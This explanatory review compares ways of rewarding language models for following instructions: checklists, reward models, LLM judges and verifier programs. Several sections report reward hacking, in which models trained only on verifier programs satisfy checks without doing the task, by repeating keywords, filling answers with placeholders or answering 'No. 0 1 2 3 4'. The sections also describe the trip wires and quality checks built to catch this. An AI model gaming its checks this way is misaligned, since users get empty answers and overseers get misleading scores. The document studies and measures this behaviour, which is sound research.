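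RLCF also differs from the single-score judge in ways besides using a checklist. It has verifier programs and importance weights, and it samples 25 scores for each checklist item instead of 25 for the whole answer, so a typical request needs several times as much judging. The model that wrote the checklists had also seen four sample answers. The run with direct checklists, which were written without sample answers, helps rule out those answers as the explanation for some of the gains. The model trained in that run beat the one trained with the single-score judge by 8.2 points on InFoBench and 2.5 on FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate, though the two were nearly level on IFEval.

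Distillation fits the same pattern. The teacher's written answers contain far more information than a choice between two answers, yet imitating them lowered the student's IFEval average by 7.5 points and its Arena-Hard score by 18.7. The student had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, and imitation may have overwritten some of what it had learned.

### One student and one score per method

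Viswanathan and colleagues report a single score for each method on each benchmark, without repeated runs or error bars. With 541 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives an IFEval score near 73% a standard error of about 1.9 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of that error, but scores would also vary between training runs. RLCF's one-prompt gain on strict IFEval and its 0.6-point lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench could easily reverse in another run. Its five-point lead over the single-score judge on FollowBench is harder to attribute to such variation, particularly since RLCF also leads that judge on all the other measures.

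*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares RLCF with the full set of alternatives on only one student model. So the Llama and OLMo results in its conference abstract don't show that Skywork or ArmoRM would have helped those models less than RLCF did.

Results were more mixed with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. This experiment compared RLCF with ordinary finetuning on WildChat conversations and left out the reward models. RLCF raised the base model's IFEval average from 38.7 to 46.2 and its InFoBench score from 74.8 to 80.5, beating finetuning on both. It also raised the FollowBench hard rate from 38.8% to 51.7%, but finetuning reached 55.8%. The Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 19.6 to 19.4, and the style-controlled score fell from 24.1 to 21.6. The claim that RLCF helps on every benchmark therefore holds only for the student model that could already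 follow instructions.

### Better for training, worse at predicting preferences

The researchers also used the checklist scores to pick the better answer in each RewardBench pair. The reward models were more accurate in most categories:

- On ordinary chat, the checklist scores were right 90.0% of the time and ArmoRM 96.9%.
- On reasoning, they were right 88.5% of the time, against 97.3% for ArmoRM and 98.1% for Skywork.
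- On safety, they were right only 71.4% of the time, against 90.5% for ArmoRM and 93.0% for Skywork.
- On the "Chat Hard" category, they were right 80.7% of the time, ahead of ArmoRM at 76.8% but behind Skywork at 89.9%.

The weak safety result is unsurprising because the better answer in many safety comparisons is a refusal, but a checklist written from a harmful request tends to list what the request asked for. The paper warns that RLCF cannot substitute for safety training.

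*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chat Hard prompt that asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two existing reward models preferred a longer answer that broke the limit, one of them because it was "more detailed". A checklist item about the number of paragraphs makes that mistake harder, which helps explain why the checklist does relatively well on Chat Hard.

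It still seems odd that the grader with lower accuracy trained the better constraint follower. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical account of how accuracy and usefulness for training can come apart. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a grader places two answers. Online training also depends on how far apart it places them. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

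Var = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two answers drawn at random from the model in training. If the grader gives nearly the same score to everything the model is likely to write, the variance is small, and so is the gradient that tells the model how to change. The paper proves that the gradient cannot grow quickly either, because the higher-order derivatives shrink along with it. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

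Var^(−1/3)

where Var is now the average over the training prompts and the other factors stay fixed.

Suppose two graders put four equally likely answers in the same, correct order. One gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They are equally accurate, but the second grader's variance is 400 times as large, so the minimum training time under the first is about seven times as long. This minimum applies to improving true quality as well as the grader's own score. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality than one that gets almost every comparison wrong. That proof uses a simplified model in which every possible answer has its own adjustable probability. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found the same relationship between variance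 and speed, and a substitute reward with higher variance sometimes worked better than the true reward.

How well a grader separates answers can also depend on which model wrote them. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering the model being trained cannot measure this.

Viswanathan and colleagues cite this work to support their own finding, but the variance theorem does not directly explain that finding. The theorem covers online methods that use the size of the reward, such as GRPO. RLCF used DPO, so the distance between scores could affect RLCF only through the filter that chose which pairs to keep.

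Razin and colleagues also point out that a grader's accuracy on a benchmark's ready-made pairs may be a poor guide to how well it judges the current student's answers during training. Each RLCF pair consists of two attempts by the same 7-billion-parameter model at an everyday request. Skywork could be excellent at spotting a faulty proof or an unsafe answer in RewardBench and still be unreliable at judging which of two similar attempts follows the instructions. Nobody has published a test of each grader's accuracy on a human-labelled sample of the student's own pairs.

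The kind of error also matters, because a grader's random mistakes partly cancel over some 52,000 training pairs, while the student learns a consistent bias. A grader that is wrong more often could therefore do less damage if its errors are less consistent. Skywork's loss on strict IFEval, which disappears under loose scoring, looks more like a learned habit than the effect of random errors.

### Later tests of the released model

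Two later papers tested the released RLCF model. No one from the RLCF team worked on either paper, but the two share several authors, so they are not fully independent of each other. Each proposes a competing method in which a reward model takes a rubric as input.

Liu and colleagues ran the official InFoBench evaluation script and obtained 81.5 for the RLCF model, compared with 84.1 in the original paper. Their score for the untrained student was also lower, at 76.0 instead of 78.1. The gain from RLCF was therefore nearly the same, at 5.5 points instead of 6.0.

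These shifts make it risky to mix figures from different papers. Liu and colleagues copied the Skywork and ArmoRM scores from the original paper without retesting those models. Comparing RLCF's new 81.5 with ArmoRM's old 83.5 would make the reward model look better, but ArmoRM's student might also have scored lower under the new conditions. The retest confirms that RLCF improves on the untrained student but provides no new evidence on whether RLCF beats reward models.

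The result on IFBench, which uses less familiar kinds of constraint, is less favourable. Liu and colleagues measured 28.2 for the RLCF model but give no score for the untrained student in the accompanying discussion. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 28.2 too. If both figures are correct, RLCF added nothing on these constraints. The identical scores could also be a coincidence, or someone may have entered the RLCF figure in the wrong row. Until someone runs both models under the same conditions, there is no good evidence that RLCF's gains extend to IFBench.

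On WildBench, the test built from real conversations, the RLCF model scored 50.5, compared with 48.7 for the untrained student. The gain was largest on coding tasks (45.0 to 48.8) and smallest on requests for information (50.7 to 51.3). Mathematics rose from 47.1 to 49.0, even though the RLCF researchers had found mathematical reasoning unchanged or slightly worse. The untrained student's scores come from an earlier paper by another group, so some of the 1.8-point difference may reflect how each group ran the test.

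Xu and colleagues also repeated RLCF. After each round of DPO, the updated student generated new answers and the grader labelled them for the next round, which brings the method closer to online training. The IFBench score rose to 32.0, the IFEval average rose from 78.6 to 79.5, and length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 37.1 to 39.2. InFoBench hardly changed, going from a retested 81.5 to 81.8, and WildBench fell from 50.5 to 49.7. If the 28.2 for the untrained student is right, the whole IFBench gain came from the extra rounds.

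## Which failures improve, and what verifier programs add

RLCF had its clearest lead over reward models and single-score judges on FollowBench. Jiang and colleagues usually added constraints of a single type to each FollowBench request, so the scores can be split by constraint type as well as by the number of constraints, which helps show which mistakes the training reduced.

### More constraints

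In the results that *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLCF helped at every level:

| Constraints | Hard rate, before | Hard rate, RLCF | Soft rate, before | Soft rate, RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
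| 5 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 79.0 | 81.0 |

The gain in the hard satisfaction rate doesn't grow steadily with the number of constraints. Each level has 107 instructions, so the 7.4-point gain at the top level amounts to about eight answers.

At that level the soft rate rose by only 2 points. The average answer missed 1.05 of its five constraints before training and 0.95 afterwards. Answers that failed had been missing about 2.3 constraints each, so a reduction this small could not have turned eight typical failures into successes. RLCF seems mostly to have fixed near misses. The answers that still failed missed about 2.5 constraints each, slightly more than the average failure before training.

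### Types of constraint

The FollowBench averages in the RLCF paper cover four of the benchmark's six types. Format constraints govern the layout, such as a table with named columns. Style constraints set the tone, such as an answer in the manner of Shakespeare. Situation constraints add background that should change the answer, such as when someone who wants to work more productively has a small child at home. Content constraints narrow what the answer may contain, such as asking for five Chinese films released before 1990 instead of any five films. The averages leave out the other two types, which are instructions that mix types and instructions that test whether a model can follow a pattern from noisy examples.

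This table gives hard satisfaction rates, including two runs in which the researchers removed part of RLCF's grader:

| Training signal | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Skywork | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 | 70.4 |
| RLCF, programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
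| RLCF, judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| RLCF | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

Full RLCF improved the student on all four types of instruction, with the largest gain on content. Training with either reward model slightly improved format and style but made the student worse on situation and content. After training on Skywork's preferences, the student satisfied nine fewer content instructions than before.

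These percentages reflect small differences in counts. RLCF adds eight successful answers out of 125 on content, six out of 150 on format, five out of 150 on style and two out of 110 on situation. The 125 content instructions come from only 25 original requests, each written at five levels, so a model that misunderstands one request may fail at several of them. Even if all 125 were independent, a score of 60% would have a standard error of 4.4 points.

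Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a model to attend to the full instruction, while other feedback may teach it to attend to only part of it. In their example, a user asks how strong economic data might affect a decision on interest rates, and also asks the model to consider inflation. A fluent answer that omits inflation might still get a high score from a reward model, but a checklist would probably have an item for it.

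This is a plausible account of how a checklist could help, but the content scores are weak evidence for it. Only 25 of the 125 content instructions are open-ended questions like this one. Another 50 require extracting particular facts from a document, and a model can attend to the whole instruction and still extract the wrong facts.

A more direct test would separate constraints that answers leave unaddressed from those they address incorrectly. If the explanation is right, RLCF should mainly reduce the first kind of failure. Researchers could also change one detail of an instruction, such as replacing inflation with unemployment, and count how often each model's answer changes to match. A third experiment would remove every item of one kind, such as those about audience, from the training checklists. The model should still improve on constraints about audience if it has learned to read the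 whole instruction, but not if it has learned separate habits.

### A translation that fooled two graders

The student's two answers to the Spanish translation request, one good and one garbled, show how the parts of RLCF's grader interact. The single-score judge and RLCF's program each gave both answers full marks. Only the item judge scored them differently, giving the good translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. A short program can't assess a translation, but it can check for signs of Spanish such as accented letters. The garbled answer opened with a few Spanish words in capitals, which may be why the program passed it.

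Averaging the program's result with the judge's score gives 97.6 for the good answer and 50 for the bad one, which cuts the difference between them from 95 points to 48. This did no harm in DPO, but it would weaken the signal in an online method that uses the size of the score.

In this example, the judge corrected the program, not the other way round. Viswanathan and colleagues present it as evidence that the two can balance each other's shortcomings, but none of their three published examples shows a program catching a mistake by the judge. In the example about a sentence with the word "dense", both answers passed the program. No program applied to the question about dyspraxia, where the judge gave 83.6 to the sensible answer and 13.6 to the broken one.

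### Removing the programs or the judge

The two reduced versions of RLCF in the table test the judge and the verifier programs separately over the whole training set. On FollowBench, the judge alone produced an average gain of 2.4 points and the programs alone 2.2, each more than half of the 3.9-point gain from using both. Adding programs to the judge increased the gain by 1.5 points.

That improvement comes entirely from content constraints, where the student trained with both graders satisfied 14 more instructions than the one trained with the judge alone. This is unexpected, because short programs can check few content constraints. Programs are good at checking layout and keywords, yet the format score was higher without them, at 68.7 instead of 64.0. Programs alone also raised the style score as much as full RLCF did, which is odd because a program can't detect a style such as Shakespearean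 prose.

The filter might explain some of this. When one answer passes a program and the other fails, the program adds 50 points to the difference on that item, which makes RLCF more likely to keep the pair. Programs can therefore affect which requests the student learns from as well as which answers it learns to prefer. But this doesn't explain why content in particular benefits, and chance could account for much of the pattern.

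Other results also suggest that checklist training does not reliably improve content scores, at least for this student. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model online with verifier programs and a judge that used checklists. The student's FollowBench scores rose from 60.7 to 73.3 on format, from 72.0 to 81.3 on style and from 77.3 to 83.6 on situation, but fell from 57.6 to 48.8 on content. Skywork, ArmoRM, imitation of the teacher and both reduced versions of RLCF also lowered its content score. Only full RLCF raised it, and that gain shrank when the judge gave fewer than 25 scores per item.

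Programs did more harm when training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Removing them raised the hard satisfaction rate from 51.7% to 55.3%, almost level with ordinary finetuning, and the gain was largest with five constraints (28.3% to 36.3%). Full RLCF left the base model's Arena-Hard win rate almost unchanged at 19.4, but RLCF without programs raised it to 23.1. Length-controlled AlpacaEval also improved, from 10.5 to 13.9. A base model probably writes more broken text than a chat model, and the Spanish example shows that a program can give broken text full marks.

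### Training on programs alone

Verifier programs influence only a few checklist items in RLCF, but Pyatkin and colleagues use them to decide the entire reward. Each of their training prompts combines an ordinary instruction with several constraints, drawn from IFEval's 25 kinds and 29 new ones. The reward adds up the constraints the answer satisfies, so it gives partial credit. GRPO compares 16 answers to each prompt. None of the 58 kinds of constraint in IFBench appear in training.

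The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student in the main RLCF experiments, from 74.7 to 89.1 on IFEval and from 31.3 to 45.9 on IFBench. The IFEval gain is far larger than RLCF's, but the comparison favours the verifier programs because the model was trained on the same kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. The IFBench gain shows that some of the skill transfers to new kinds of constraint. RLCF has no confirmed gain on IFBench.

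Transfer was uneven across constraint types. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's accuracy on IFBench rose from 7.0% to 48.1% for constraints about words and from 13.3% to 36.7% for those about sentences, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% for counting constraints. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the test prompts never have more than three. A model trained only on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits between 1 and 20 than a model trained on both ranges.

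The researchers also used the programs to build preference pairs for DPO. On the same prompts, the DPO model scored 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench, while the GRPO model scored 89.7 and 30.6. In this comparison, the advantage of online training was almost entirely on familiar constraints.

The main drawback of program-only training is that the model neglects the task. One prompt in the paper is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with added requirements for at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem. To measure the effect more widely, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer served the prompt with its constraints removed. The model's scores were lower after program-only training than before it, on both IFEval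 and IFBench prompts.

They then added a reward model as a check on quality. If V is the programs' reward and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. An answer gets no reward for general quality unless it satisfies at least one constraint. With this reward, Tülu scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 21.3 for programs alone and 33.5 before training. It scored 86.1 on IFEval. On IFBench it scored only 30, compared with 44.6 for programs alone and 25.5 before training. The paper describes the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench. The combined run may also have been shorter and used eight answers per prompt, so the reward model may not explain the whole difference.

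In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem on newer models by training four versions of Qwen3 and one of Tülu 3 on verifier programs alone. Average accuracy on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. On FollowBench, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which grade with rubrics, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. For the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning, FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate dropped from 53.8% to 48.1%.

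Commercial-scale models do this too. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantial explanation that the judges scored at 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the program but scored 2.00 for quality.

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy, CALIF, that needs neither a judge nor a reward model. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The researchers then calculate the likelihood of each answer under the starting model, given only the plain request. During training, an answer that satisfies at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its likelihood falls between these two values. An answer above the upper value gets no bonus, because repetitive text is easy to predict and would otherwise score well. CALIF kept average quality at 4.59 and raised IFBench accuracy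 to 34.6%.

Like the added reward model, CALIF preserves quality but loses more than half of the gain in constraint following. The real loss may be smaller, because some of the answers that produced the higher scores met their constraints by barely responding to the request.

### Giving each constraint to the right grader

RLCF averages the scores that a program and a judge give the same checklist item. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead sends each constraint to one or the other. Programs check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judges everything else.

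They based this division on a test in which a grader must pick the answer that follows the instruction better. (This test is called IFBench but is unrelated to the IFBench by Pyatkin and colleagues.) When the worse answer broke a length, format or keyword constraint, programs chose correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke a style or content constraint, programs chose correctly 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the scores far below 50% probably mean that the test counts ties as errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in RLCF, scored 19.7% on the constraints that code can check. RLCF samples the judge many times per item, which may make it more accurate, but the result still supports using programs for such items when the programs are sound.

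The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints. A language model wrote many of the constraints to fit existing answers, which avoids impossible combinations. The researchers checked the generated programs by hand, a safeguard that RLCF lacks, and found almost no errors. Each answer gets one point if it passes all its programs and another if QwQ-32B judges, in a single reading, that it meets all the remaining constraints. The reward is the average of the two scores.

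Peng and colleagues trained an early version of Tülu 3, which had not yet had any preference training, with several variants of this reward:

| Grader during training | IFEval, strict (per prompt) | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B, checkable constraints ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
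| Programs only, other constraints ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Programs and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Multi-IF tests constraints over several turns of conversation, and CFBench covers many types of constraint. The cleanest comparison, between the second and third rows, suggests that programs add two to three points on each test when the judge is capable. The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though programs still checked the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests most. Peng and colleagues suspect that judging several constraints at once requires the step-by-step reasoning that QwQ-32B does before it answers.

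Training with verifier programs alone lowered the CFBench score below its starting point. The IFEval result was also far below the 92.2 that Pyatkin and colleagues reached with another version of Tülu 3, but much of the difference comes from the training sets. About 78% of the constraints in the VerIF data need a judge, so using programs alone left most of each instruction unchecked. The programs also gave no credit to an answer that failed any check.

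The combined reward did not harm general chat the way program-only training did. Tülu's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, although a model with so little chat training had plenty of room to improve. The score of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

A small classifier can also cover the constraints that programs miss, in place of a judge. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) trains one on pairs of answers to the same instruction, written with and without a given constraint. It assumes that the answer written with the constraint follows it better, so the classifier needs no human labels.

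### Catching shortcuts

To measure how often models trained with verifier programs cheat, Guo and colleagues wrote "trip wires", instructions that invite a known shortcut, along with programs that detect it. For example, an instruction might ask for a blog title inside double angle brackets and give "<<title>>" as the pattern. A model that copies the placeholder satisfies a simple program without writing a title. Other trip wires catch dummy list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The researchers keep trip wires out of the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid detection.

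When the reward came only from programs, the model took a shortcut on up to 65.7% of the trap instructions. In one failure, from a run without the safeguard described below, the task was to name the British Basketball League team based in Plymouth and include two placeholders in square brackets. The model filled its answer with placeholders such as "[team]" and "[author]" and never named the Plymouth Raiders, even though the name was in the prompt.

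The safeguard, IntentCheck, is a judge that decides whether the answer does what the user wanted. Under IFDecorator's rule, an answer earns a reward only if it passes IntentCheck, every program and every criterion that needs a judge. RLCF's universal item has a similar purpose but is much weaker, because an answer that fails it loses only that item's share of the score.

Such a strict reward can leave GRPO with no successful answers to learn from, so Guo and colleagues selected their training instructions by difficulty. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt each candidate eight times and kept those it completed one to four times. After further filtering, 3,625 remained. Offline methods worked poorly on this set. Even with 64 answers per instruction, only about a fifth of the instructions yielded a useful pair for DPO, and DPO training left the 7-billion-parameter student slightly worse on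 IFEval.

IntentCheck reduced the rate of shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent them. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 90.0% accuracy on IFEval when trained without IntentCheck and 83.7% when trained with it, so the version that took more shortcuts would have looked better on IFEval alone.

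## Item verdicts against one overall verdict in online training

Training on RLCF's checklist grades produced a better model than training on a judge's single scores, but that training was offline and the two graders differed in more than the checklist. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by training a model online with GRPO and having a judge grade each answer either item by item or with one yes-or-no verdict on the whole.

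The checklist version is called Soft-RLVR. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually means training on tasks that a program can check, and "soft" refers to the partial credit. None of the baselines used a learned reward model, so the experiments compare two ways of using a judge and don't show whether checklists work better than reward models.

### A judge that rules can check

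The student was Command R7B, a small Cohere model with some extra finetuning on mathematics and code. Its 56,339 training prompts contain constraints of the 25 types in IFEval, so exact rules could have graded every answer. Dash and colleagues used these rules to evaluate the trained model, to measure how often the judge was wrong, and to train one extra model as an upper reference, but not to compute the checklist reward.

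Before training, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight items. At each step the student wrote eight answers per prompt. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B (two open models from OpenAI), read the instruction, one answer and one item, and replied yes or no. The reward was the share of items that got a yes. It used no weights, verifier programs or repeated samples from the judge, so training with it tests the checklist almost on its own.

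In Cohere's summary of the work, Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, followed by "Happy reading!" An answer that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8. An answer that only expresses a preference for science fiction earns 0. A perfect all-or-nothing judge would give both answers 0.

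### Less noise, but credit for failure

A judge's mistakes matter because they change the update to the model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the basic policy-gradient update is

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the group average. The gradient term is the same whoever does the grading. The squared distance between the judge's update and the ideal one is therefore proportional to (R − S)², where S is 1 if the answer truly meets every requirement and 0 if it does not.

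Four rates describe the judge:

- p is the chance that the overall verdict passes a complete answer, and q the chance that it rejects an incomplete one.
- p′ is the chance that an item verdict is yes when the answer meets the item, and q′ the chance that it is no when the answer doesn't.

The difference α′ = p′ + q′ − 1 measures how much more likely a yes is when the answer truly meets the item than when it doesn't. Dash and colleagues also define a relaxation gap, Δ, as the share of items the answer truly meets minus S. This gap is zero for a complete answer. For an incomplete answer, it equals the share of items met, which is the credit that even a perfect item judge would give a failed answer.

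Averaging reduces noise. A yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 with five items.

Now take an incomplete answer, for which S = 0. The overall verdict is wrong with probability 1 − q, and the error is then a full point, so its expected squared error is 1 − q. The checklist reward has an average of 1 − q′ + α′Δ, and its expected squared error is the square of that average plus the variance. The checklist is therefore sure to do at least as well if

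(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

For complete answers it is enough that p′ is at least as large as p.

Dash and colleagues measured these rates on the untrained student's answers, with the true constraints as checklist items:

| Judge | p | q | p′ | q′ | α′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.477 | 0.662 | 0.873 | 0.717 | 0.590 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 0.709 | 0.860 | 0.712 | 0.572 |

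For the 20B judge and five items, the condition becomes (0.283 + 0.590Δ)² + 0.05 ≤ 0.338, which holds if Δ is at most about 0.43. An answer that meets two of the five items satisfies the condition, but the book list without authors does not, because its gap is 0.8. A longer checklist would not help, because the squared average alone exceeds 0.338 once the gap is above about 0.51.

Using the exact variances in place of the upper limit gives these expected squared errors for the 20B judge:

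| Items met, of five | Checklist | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The largest difference is in the bottom row. The 20B judge rejects more than half of all complete answers when it gives one overall verdict, but recognises a met requirement 87% of the time when it judges each item separately. With the 120B judge, the allowed gap shrinks to about 0.35, so an answer that meets two of five items no longer qualifies.

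The paper reports that the partial-credit bias was small enough to pass its test on 81.5% of the sampled answers. For an incomplete answer, the test requires α′Δ ≤ q′ − q, which limits the gap to about 0.09 with the 20B judge and 0.01 with the 120B judge. On a short list, an incomplete answer can therefore pass only if it meets none of the items. The measurement used the true constraints as items, and a prompt with a single constraint leaves no room for partial credit. DeepSeek-R1's checklists are longer and leave plenty of room for it, so the share of answers that pass was probably lower in training.

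However, the analysis treats near misses more harshly than GRPO does. It counts any reward for a failed answer as an error, even a constant amount that every answer receives by mistake. GRPO subtracts the group average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that this removes a constant rate of false passes. The remaining signal depends on how well the reward separates the answers in a group.

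With the 20B judge's rates, checklist grading scores a complete answer 0.118 higher on average than one that meets four of five items, and the overall verdict scores it 0.139 higher. But the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.22 for the checklist and 0.69 for the overall verdict. So the checklist still identifies the complete answer more reliably, provided that the item errors are independent and the overall verdict is no worse on near misses than on other failures. Partial credit can do harm when no answer in the group is complete. GRPO then reinforces the best of the failures, which is useful early in training but could also teach a model to skip the hardest requirement.

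### When item errors go together

The 1/(4K) limit assumes that a mistake on one item makes a mistake on the next no more likely. If the verdicts have an average correlation of r, the limit becomes

[1 + (K − 1)r] / (4K)

If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the limit for five items doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The allowed gap for the 20B judge drops from 0.43 to 0.35, and the answer that meets two items no longer satisfies the condition. If the errors were perfectly correlated, five verdicts would be as noisy as one, and the allowed gap would be about 0.02.

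Some correlation between item verdicts is likely because a fluent answer can make a judge more generous on every item. Educational researchers call this the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score student essays on several qualities and found that scores from a single call reflected a common impression. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. Soft-RLVR uses a separate call for each item, but every call still includes the whole answer.

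The same formula limits the benefit of adding more judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded the same labelled items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Together they were as informative as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a similar limit in training. The choice among five judges substantially affected the trained model, but a plain average of their scores did no better than the best single judge. An ensemble beat every single judge when it gave more weight to confident verdicts and left out answers the judges strongly disagreed on.

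Unequal weights also reduce the benefit of averaging, but usually not by much. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that a weighted checklist averages noise as well as (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² equally weighted items would. By this formula, RLCF's six-item checklist for the fire-service question, including the universal item, is equivalent to 5.9 equally weighted items. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues also note that systematic errors don't average away. If a judge consistently accepts a table of contents as a finished report, adding similar items will give it more chances to make the same mistake.

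### The advantage depends on the judge

After 500 steps, the models scored as follows on IFEval:

| Training reward | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 73.89 |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.20 |
| One overall verdict, 20B judge | 80.80 |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.00 |
| One overall verdict, 120B judge | 85.58 |
| Exact rules | 88.92 |

Both kinds of verdict produced large gains. The checklist was 3.4 points better with the smaller judge (about 18 prompts) and 0.6 points worse with the larger one (about three prompts). Dash and colleagues swept learning rates, kept the best run for each setting, and reported no repeated runs or error bars. The 0.6-point difference is therefore effectively a tie, and the 3.4-point difference could be partly luck.

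The direction of the result fits the analysis, since checklists should help most when the overall verdict is noisy. The size of the result is harder to explain, because the students trained on the two signals ended up performing equally well even though the 120B judge was still much better at recognising a met item (86%) than a complete answer (55%).

One possible reason is that a noisy judge mainly slows learning down. In *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a simplified model of GRPO assumes that the judge's errors are random. If f is the share of failing answers, it falls at a rate proportional to

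(J/σ) · f²(1 − f)²

where J = p + q − 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect judge. For the overall verdict, J is 0.139 with the 20B judge and 0.261 with the 120B judge, and σ is nearly the same, so the larger judge should teach almost twice as fast. On this account, the student trained on the 20B judge's overall verdicts was simply behind at step 500, and a longer run might close the gap.

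The theory's predictions are too optimistic for fixed training budgets, though. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, adding artificial errors to the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards but only 14.6 to 16.0 when J was 0.3. False passes did more damage than false rejections at the same J. This difference may have helped the overall verdict here, because it wrongly rejected 52% of complete answers but wrongly passed only 34% of incomplete ones.

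Some of those rejections may not have been mistakes. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books with their authors and requires the answer to end with "Happy Reading!" An answer naming *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the rules, which check only the number of items and the closing phrase. A judge that reads the whole answer might reject it because many people class both books as political fiction. Such a rejection counts as an error in the measured value of p, even though it is based on a reasonable reading of the request.

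IFEval has the same limitation. It can't measure whether a model trained on overall verdicts gives more sensible answers, and the program-only experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues show how far constraint scores and answer quality can diverge. Dash and colleagues report no chat benchmark. They also trained on the same kinds of constraint IFEval tests, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

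The researchers tested the students on mathematics, which was absent from this stage of training. With the 120B judge, the checklist student scored 90.2 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 88.0 for the student trained on overall verdicts and 87.6 before training. Partial credit may give a more informative signal, as the researchers suggest, but a two-point difference on 500 problems is weak evidence for that.

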